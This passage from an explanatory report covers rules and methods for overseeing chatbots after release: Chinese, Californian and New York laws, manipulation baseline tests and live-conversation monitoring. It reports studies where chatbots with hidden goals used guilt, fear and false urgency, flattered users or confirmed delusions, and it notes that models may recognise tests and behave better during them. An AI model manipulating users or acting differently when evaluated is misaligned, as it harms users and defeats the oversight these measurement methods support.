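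The Measures don't define excessive dependence. Suppose one user talks to a companion for three hours every night after the children are asleep, and another talks for 40 minutes a day but has stopped answering friends' calls. A rule based on hours would flag the first user, though the second may be more dependent. To notice the second, a provider has to analyse private conversations. Under the Measures, it generally can't share those conversations without the user's consent or use sensitive personal information from them for training without separate consent.

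#### When a provider must assess the service again

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when:

- it launches a human-like service or adds related features;
- new technology significantly changes the service;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- there are safety risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
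- the authorities specify another reason or ask for an assessment.

A companion app that launches with 20,000 users would need one assessment at launch, another when it adds voice calls, and a third when it reaches 100,000 monthly users, even if the product hasn't changed since the second. If the company then rewrites the system prompt to make the character clingier, it isn't clear whether the app would need a fourth, because the rewrite adds no feature and uses no new technology. Yet the rewrite might influence users more than the voice calls did.

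The report must cover safety measures, training data, the handling of users in crisis, protections for children and older people, complaints, and the correction of known problems. It must also give the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. These figures would help a regulator notice that teenagers' sessions had doubled since an update. They wouldn't show whether the update caused the increase or whether the teenagers were worse off. The Measures don't require a holdout group.

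Provincial regulators review the reports on paper every year, but the Measures don't expressly require providers to repeat their assessments each year. If a provider has not done its assessment properly, regulators can order a new one, and they can inspect the company in person. App stores must check that companion apps have completed their assessments and filings, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

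The fines are small. Where other laws set no penalty, authorities start with a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the problem, and can suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. For violations that harm someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion. A successful app could pay that from a day's revenue, but would lose far more money if it were removed from the app stores.

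### American state laws

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so states are legislating separately. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. The results can be very different, as in California and New York.

#### California

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to systems that give human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This test depends on what the system can do, whereas the EU's depends on the provider's stated purpose. A general assistant with a friendly manner and a memory may therefore be a companion chatbot in California, even if its developer never advertised it as one. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, business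 operations, technical help and similar tasks, along with some video game characters and smart speakers.

Operators, the companies that offer these chatbots to Californians, must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

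Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The office will publish data from the reports. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

This count will be hard to interpret. If referrals rise from 4,000 to 6,000, the chatbot may have distressed more people, gained more users or become better at recognising distress. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should help, but it doesn't require operators to report the number of users or the share of crises that the system missed. The report also doesn't cover manipulation or emotional reliance, so an increase in users' dependence on a companion wouldn't appear in it.

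A second law, SB 1119, adds more substantial duties to protect children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law also limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

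The important duties for oversight after release are that operators must assess risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and undergo an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Accounts differ on how often the assessment is due. CalMatters' summary of a June version of the bill says one was required before the release of any new or substantially modified companion chatbot from July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, updated after the signing, describes an annual assessment. Under the June version, a chatbot that changes every fortnight could need many assessments a year, while one that never changes would need no more after release, even if its users change. Since the accounts conflict, a cautious operator would plan to assess both annually and before each new release or substantial modification.

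The June version also deleted SB 243's separate provisions for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. A company that builds its compliance programme around SB 243 alone will therefore probably need different protections for children by the time its first report is due.

#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is a design ban that prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Several of them involve the forms of influence that most worry researchers. A chatbot may not flatter minors, make emotional appeals to them, imply a personal relationship with them or encourage them to keep conversations secret.

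The law also bars a chatbot from using health information or other personal matters that a minor shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This would remove much of what makes a companion feel like a friend, and it should also reduce the extra sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found when models had a memory profile. But if a 15-year-old who mentioned an eating disorder last week asks for a diet today, the chatbot couldn't use that potentially useful information.

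Despite its name, the law covers nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation, including general assistants. It exempts companies' internal tools, as well as bots for customer service, research or technical help that can't respond on other topics. Operators can offer the banned features to adults, but only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. Under the fallback rules on age checks, they can't simply take users' word that they are adults. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare.

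S9051B sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. But it does not require operators to monitor conversations, measure effects on users or report anything. The attorney general has to run a complaints website, which will work better for some features than others. A parent who sees a sexual message will recognise the problem, but a teenager is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with them too much.

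In practice, companies will still need to monitor. If a chatbot sends New York's teenagers a million replies a day and 1% of them are flattering, the attorney general could cite 10,000 replies a day. No current training method removes sycophancy completely, so a careful operator will want to know how often its chatbot flatters users. But operators have no duty to measure this rate, or to disclose it if they do.

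New York's older law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires safety protocols for users in crisis, according to the governor's notice reproduced by Flack Broadcasting. It protects adults as well, and the new law leaves it in place.

General consumer law also applies. Levy reports that in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such a case can force a company to hand over internal records, but only after somebody has found enough evidence to sue.

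### The voluntary NIST framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers companies a four-part method for managing AI risks: govern, map, measure and manage. This means a company makes someone responsible, works out who could be harmed, tests for those harms and acts on the results.

Under the framework, companies should monitor AI systems in use and plan for user feedback, appeals, incidents, changes and retirement. This is closer to lifetime governance than anything in S9051B. A 2024 companion document on generative AI also lists emotional entanglement and over-reliance among the risks of people interacting with these systems, which gives companies that follow it a reason to look for emotional reliance.

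NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows its framework, and the framework sets no threshold for how much reliance is too much. A company could claim to follow it after running a year-long study of its users or after just adding a feedback button. State law can give the framework some legal weight. In Texas, for example, a company that discovers a violation of the state's 2025 AI law through its own internal review can use substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI guidance to help defend itself.

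A company with no binding duty can reasonably start with the framework, but a regulator can conclude little from the company's claim to follow it without seeing the monitoring plan and the results.

### Three systems compared

The table applies these rules to three invented products. The first is a general assistant whose developer trained the model, signed the Code and lets teenagers use the service. The second is a text-based companion app from a start-up that rents its model. The third is a sales agent on a loan comparison website, which can discuss only loans and doesn't score applicants.

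The fewest duties apply to the sales agent, although its advice can leave someone in debt for years. The American companion laws largely exempt it because it doesn't behave like a friend, and Article 72 doesn't cover it because recommending a loan isn't assessing creditworthiness. Financial regulation may fill part of this gap. Britain's Consumer Duty, for instance, requires financial firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get, whether the advice comes from a person or a chatbot. A company in a regulated trade should therefore check that trade's rules as well as the rules on AI.

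| Regime | General assistant | Companion app | Sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72 | No duty, unless someone gives it a high-risk purpose | No duty, unless it is a medical device or has another high-risk purpose | No duty, unless it starts to assess creditworthiness |
| EU, Code of Practice | Developer monitors for large-scale manipulation | No duty on the start-up; the model's provider has one if it signed | No duty on the website; the model's provider has one if it signed |
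| China, Interim Measures | Exempt unless it offers continuing emotional interaction | Monitoring, reminders, crisis intervention and safety assessments | Exempt unless it builds an emotional relationship with customers |
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Probably covered if it can sustain a relationship: crisis reports, child-risk assessment and audit | Covered: the same duties | Probably exempt if used only for customer service |
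| New York, S9051B | Design ban for minors; no monitoring or reporting duty | Design ban for minors; no monitoring or reporting duty | Exempt if it can't discuss other topics |
| NIST framework | Voluntary monitoring | Voluntary monitoring | Voluntary monitoring |
| Main gap | Flattery and bad advice that affect adults one at a time | Emotional reliance among adults in the EU and the US | Costly advice, with no AI-specific monitoring duty on the website |

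## Setting a baseline test that can be repeated

Suppose the provider of a companion app releases an update, checks a sample of replies and finds guilt trips in 11% of them. The update may have made the app more manipulative, or the app may have been just as manipulative before. To find out, the provider needs the previous version's rate on the same test. The EU, Chinese and American rules on chatbots don't prescribe such a test, so providers have to build one or use someone else's.

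The test is only useful if nothing but the product changes between runs. The provider therefore has to use the same test messages, the same definition of each tactic and the same version of any AI model that marks the replies. If people take part, it also has to keep recruitment, pay and the control group's materials the same. The provider should test the whole product, including the system prompt, memory and tools, not just the model.

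The provider should also decide before the test how big a rise would delay a release. If the team chooses the threshold after seeing the result, a week before launch, it will find reasons to call the rise small.

### Fixed prompts, simulated users and people

The quickest test uses a fixed set of prompts. The provider sends the same few thousand messages to each version, such as "I'm off to bed, goodnight", and counts the replies that use manipulative tactics. This takes only hours, so a company can do it every time it rewrites the system prompt. Akbulut and colleagues mention DarkBench, a benchmark that covers sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. Prompts like these measure a chatbot's propensity to manipulate, but single messages can't show what it does after a user has said no three times, or whether anyone would give in.

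A second AI model can play the user, which lets a conversation develop. Akbulut and colleagues gave their simulated users high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. Simulation produced far more conversations than they could have collected from volunteers, and let them test behaviour too aggressive to try on people. But the chatbot manipulated simulated users much more often than real people. When its instructions called for manipulative tactics, it used them in 64.5% of replies to simulated users and 30.3% of replies to real people. When it only had a hidden goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%.

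Simulated users may still be good enough for comparing two versions, because the two sets of instructions ranked in the same order with them as with real people. But a company that measures 22% with simulated users before launch and 9% with real users afterwards cannot take the drop as evidence of improvement.

Only experiments with people measure efficacy. Volunteers state a view, talk to the chatbot and state their view again, while a control group does something else. These experiments are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test whether a chatbot can cause it. They also usually involve adults having one short conversation, so measuring effects that build up over months requires studies of actual users. A sensible schedule might use fixed prompts for every change, simulated users for every new model version and experiments with people for major releases.

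### Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people

The most complete published example of a repeatable baseline test is the March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was about a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but with more drawbacks. The researchers then assigned about a third of them at random to each of three conditions:

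- **Explicit steering:** the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the chatbot had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- **Information cards:** participants read cards that also favoured one side, and didn't talk to an AI.

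People in the first two groups exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also commit some of their bonus pay, by donating to a campaign group in the policy experiments, staking money on their chosen investment in the finance experiments, or paying for a trial of the supplement in the health experiments. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

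The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. "Strengthened" means people moved at least halfway from their starting point to the extreme on the same side. "Changed sides" means they crossed the midpoint in the direction the chatbot or cards favoured.

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
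| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot's effects on beliefs and money were both largest in finance. In the policy experiments, it changed beliefs and persuaded more people to sign petitions, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. The difference in health purchases could also be due to chance.

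Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of strengthening a financial view were 4.76 times as high with explicit steering as with cards, but the share of people who did so was about 2.9 times as high (49% versus 17%).

In health, however, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other domains. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. A company could therefore make its chatbot look more persuasive just by writing less persuasive cards, which is a good reason to keep the control group's materials the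 same in every test.

India differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Britain and the United States were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons according to the study's appendix, or 9 of 14 according to its main text. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money even though fewer of them strengthened their views, so a test of beliefs alone would have missed much of what they did. But these comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so they can't show whether Indian participants responded more strongly to AI or were more willing to sign or pay in general.

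### How reliable the AI judge was

The 30.3% and 8.8% figures come from another language model, which checked every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. The list doesn't include flattery or claims of love or loneliness, so the provider of a companion app would have to add and validate its own definitions.

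On clear examples that outside experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the manipulative replies, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged were manipulative. On a harder set drawn from replies that an earlier version had flagged, the judge agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time.

They also asked experts to label a few of the hard cases, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable definition of manipulation than laypeople do, which is a generous reading because 0.15 is still close to chance. The 8.8% is safer to use for comparing versions under the same judge than as the true rate of manipulation.

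The 8.8% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the chatbot had a hidden goal. In tests with simulated users, a version told only to help the person decide used the tactics in 1.9% of replies.

### What a regulator misses by testing only one thing

A regulator that measured only propensity in the policy experiments would conclude that the chatbot explicitly instructed to manipulate was more than three times as bad as the other. It might then approve the other chatbot as safe, even though the two changed people's minds about equally often (49% and 46%, a difference that could be due to chance).

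A regulator that measures only efficacy would treat the two chatbots as equivalent and miss the process harm to everyone the first one tried to frighten or shame. It also couldn't distinguish a chatbot that persuades people with accurate figures from one that persuades them with lies, because both change beliefs.

Individual tactics don't reliably predict success either. In the policy experiments, people were less likely to come to agree with the chatbot when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations. The chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade.

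The two measures are most informative together. If manipulative tactics become more common after an update but people's beliefs shift no more than before, the provider has a process harm to fix. If beliefs shift more while the tactics stay rare, something else is persuading people, and the provider needs to find out what.

### Persuasion by sheer volume

The chatbot may just give people more information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The study comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI.

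In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Random online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3. Forty-three of the debaters reached 9.7 after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

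In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across groups, persuasion closely followed the number of claims, whether or not they were true. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

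A baseline test should record the length of replies, the number and accuracy of factual claims, and any manipulative tactics. An update that doubles the length of a loan chatbot's answers could make it much more persuasive without adding any guilt-tripping, and the update would still pass a test that counted only manipulative tactics.

The 13 points measure how persuasive AI could be when instructed to persuade, not how much an ordinary assistant persuades people by accident. They also reflect what people thought straight after the conversation. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

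### How many replies a comparison needs

Suppose the May version of a chatbot uses manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies, and the provider wants to know if the June version has reached 11%. With 100 replies from each, the expected difference is about two replies, which could easily be luck. The usual formula for the number of independent replies needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

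Here p₁ is 0.088 and p₂ is 0.11. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.178 ÷ 0.000484, or about 2,900 replies per version. Detecting a rise half as large, to 9.9%, would take about 11,000 replies per version.

Replies from the same conversation aren't independent. Once a chatbot has started to make someone feel guilty, it will probably continue, so a second guilt trip adds less information than one in a new conversation. To allow for this, the provider multiplies n by:

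1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is how alike those replies are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five replies per conversation and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so the provider needs about 5,200 replies from 1,040 conversations. If ρ were 1, each conversation would count as a single reply, and the provider would need 2,900 conversations. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and a provider can estimate its own ρ from the first run of the test. The same problem arises if a provider sends one prompt 100 times and counts the replies as independent.

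Experiments on efficacy need even more people. In the policy experiments with non-explicit steering, 46% of participants who started on the other side switched to the view the chatbot promoted. Detecting a rise to 50% would take about 2,450 such people per version. Only 43% of participants in that condition started on the other side, so the provider would have to recruit about 5,700. At £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid, 20 minutes each would cost about £23,000 before bonuses and fees, for each version and each domain. Akbulut and colleagues had 508 people in this group. Comparing two versions with groups of that size would reliably detect only a rise of at least about nine points.

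Testing eight tactics in three domains and three countries involves 72 comparisons, and three or four of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The provider should therefore choose one or two main measures before the test and treat results on the others as findings to investigate further.

### How baseline tests go wrong

Akbulut and colleagues made their protocols and materials public so that others could repeat the work, but public material can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then behave better in the published scenarios, such as a conversation about police facial recognition, but not in others. A provider can guard against this by keeping a second set of scenarios private. If manipulation falls on the public set but not on the private one, the improvement probably isn't real. The private set also becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting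 the model until it passes.

Publishing test results can also be dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly to protect privacy and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their effect on people to train a more persuasive model.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness, which includes a model working out facts about the setting it is running in. The ability was therefore limited but present.

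Fixed prompts are probably the easiest for a chatbot to recognise as a test, because few real users begin by saying that they are lonely, recently widowed and have £40,000 in savings. Messages modelled on real conversations are harder to spot. A provider can also run the test twice, once with a hint that it is an evaluation. If the chatbot behaves much better with the hint, its score without the hint is less reliable. If it behaves the same, it may have recognised the test both times, so the provider still needs to check the rate in live conversations.

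Finally, the judge can change. Suppose 7% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and the judge catches 94% of them but also wrongly flags 2.4% of the harmless replies. The measured rate is then 8.8%. If a new version of the judge wrongly flags 4.8%, the measured rate is 11%, the same rise as in the earlier example, though the chatbot hasn't changed. A provider should keep using the same version of the judge and store every reply it tests. When it has to replace the judge, it can run the new one on the stored replies, so that one judge has scored both the old replies and the new ones.

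### What AI companies do

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to using a baseline. It defines a critical level of manipulative ability, at which a model could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. Lower "alert thresholds" are meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. The framework calls the critical level exploratory and gives no figure for what counts as a substantial change.

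Google DeepMind has compared versions in this way. It reported in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than a non-AI baseline, not significantly more effective than earlier models, and below the alert threshold. The lack of a significant difference from earlier models is reassuring only if the experiments were large enough to detect a meaningful increase.

The critical level concerns harmful outcomes from a model's capabilities, so a model could use guilt far more often than its predecessor without getting any closer to that level. Decisions about the threshold are also largely internal. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for limited external accountability.

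xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes assessments of harmful manipulation, weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 study of how persuasive its models were.

OpenAI relies more on controls after release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of severe risk, which don't include persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another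 version of the framework in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its legal duties, does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation, and describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing before it.

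Relying on monitoring after release is reasonable for covert influence campaigns, because a campaign may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts that can be recognized only by the pattern of accounts behind them. The argument for waiting is much weaker for a chatbot that flatters or shames its own users, because a few thousand test conversations could reveal that behavior before anyone is exposed to it.

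## Monitoring live conversations

A baseline test covers only the situations its designers thought of. ChatGPT offered to help some users talk to spirits or build a force field vest, and OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

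To monitor live conversations, the company first defines the pattern to look for. It then samples conversations, has an AI model classify them, checks the model's classifications against those of human experts and estimates how common the pattern is. Finally, it compares how common the pattern is across topics, product versions and groups of users.

### Defining the pattern and drawing a sample

"Unhealthy influence" is too vague for a classifier. The most detailed public example of a workable definition comes from a January 2026 study at Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could *disempower* people, by which they mean leave them with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or with actions that go against their values. They defined three kinds of distortion:

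- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

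Each has four levels, from none to severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion is severe. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user treats the chatbot as an authority, is attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable.

These definitions capture sycophancy and emotional reliance better than they capture manipulative tactics such as guilt trips.

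The sample should be random, because the conversations that users rate or report aren't typical. Sharma and colleagues sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The company also has to decide whether to count users or messages. If someone sends 200 messages in a week and two of them suggest mania, that person counts as one user with signs of mania, even though only 1% of their messages show any.

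### Classifying conversations and checking the classifier

A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding. It kept 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated those on all seven scales.

The first step saves money but misses some cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 12% of the conversations that the large model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

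To check the large model, a person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. The model chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is generous because it counts "mild" as a success when the person said "moderate", and many of the study's results depend on the boundary between those two levels. All 50 conversations were in English, so the check is little evidence of how well the model rates conversations in Hindi or Spanish.

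Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often the model raises a false alarm. Even if it had raised none in 50 harmless conversations, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 6%. The results did include some false alarms. The scale for users who treat the chatbot as their master also flagged users who made the chatbot call *them* master.

### Why most flags for a rare problem are wrong

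A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. Even a specificity of 99% isn't enough when the problem is rare.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, 700 out of a million users would show such signs. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 630 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people. Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, about 6%, would be correct.

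A much larger share of the same classifier's flags would be correct if manipulation were more common. If 8.8% of replies were manipulative, as in Google DeepMind's test of a chatbot with a hidden goal, about 90% of the flags would be correct.

In the rare case, a company that simply reported the share of users flagged would say 1.06%, about 15 times the true figure. Epidemiologists correct for this with a standard formula:

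true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.99 − 1), which gives back 0.0007, or 0.07%. But the company has to know the specificity very precisely. The table shows the results when the true specificity is 99% and the company's estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Specificity the company assumes | Corrected estimate | Users per million |
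|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.04% | An impossible negative number |
| 99.0% | 0.07% | 700 |
| 99.1% | 0.18% | About 1,800 |

The company would need about 38,000 cases that experts had confirmed as harmless to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, and it would still face the whole range in the table.

Having experts check a random sample of the flags is cheaper. If they reviewed 1,000 and found 59 real cases, the company could estimate the true rate at between 0.05% and 0.09%, assuming its sensitivity figure was right. Sensitivity is harder to check because, in this example, only about one in 14,000 unflagged users is a missed case.

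Another option is to run a second classifier on everything the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 85% of the flags they agreed on would be correct. In practice, the two might make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who is writing dialogue for a delusional character.

Companies often say that the trend matters more than the level, which is reasonable if the classifier's error rates stay the same. But a real change can be hard to detect. If the true rate doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, the share of users flagged would rise only from 1.06% to 1.12%. A drop in specificity of about 0.06 points would produce the same rise, and this might happen if many more users began writing horror stories with the chatbot.

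Small companies can review flags more easily. A companion app with 20,000 weekly users and the same classifier would get about 212 flags a week, of which 13 would be correct. Its staff could review every flag if its users had agreed to that.

### What Anthropic found

Sharma and colleagues found that severe distortion was rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion and about 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

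These figures describe the *potential* for harm, so someone who asks for help with a love letter, sends it unchanged and is delighted with the result may still count towards action distortion. The rates are also uncertain for the reasons above, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise.

#### Topics, versions and users

Personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all conversations, so the overall average understates the risk in personal ones. A company with a limited budget for expert review should spend more of it on personal topics.

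Even a sample of 1.5 million conversations can be too small when the company divides it by model version. The sample contained about 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion. Claude Opus 4, an older model, accounted for 0.06% of traffic, or about 900 conversations. At the average rate, those would include less than one case. The popular versions have enough cases to compare, but people choose their own model, so a difference between two versions could come from the people who use them.

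To compare groups of users, the company also has to know who belongs to each one. It can usually detect a user's language, but it may have to guess their age or ask for proof of it.

#### The rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend by classifying more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

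The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before that increase can't fully explain it, because the rise continued gradually over several months. People also brought more personal topics to Claude, but rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

The worrying share of rated conversations could rise even if worrying conversations have not become more common. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and most of the others are complaints about broken code. If the next model writes better code and 500 of those complaints disappear, the worrying share rises from 5% to 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations was right. To be able to tell next time, a company should store a small random sample of classifications every month, along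 with the model and classifier versions.

#### Users liked the conversations that were flagged

Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. This held even where users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. The share was below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regretting it.

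A company that relies on ratings and complaints will therefore miss many of the cases it most needs to find. OpenAI also has AI models search for failures directly. It reports that these models, which review millions of conversations, found some problems that users did not seem to have noticed.

High ratings could also make the next model worse if the company trains on them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training picked the best. Choosing among more replies made little difference to how likely the selected reply was to be disempowering. The reward model therefore did not amplify the problem, as raw user ratings might, but did not remove it.

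### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's October 2025 figures give the percentages of users who show signs of distress or attachment, regardless of what the chatbot said to them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users to convert these percentages into numbers of people.

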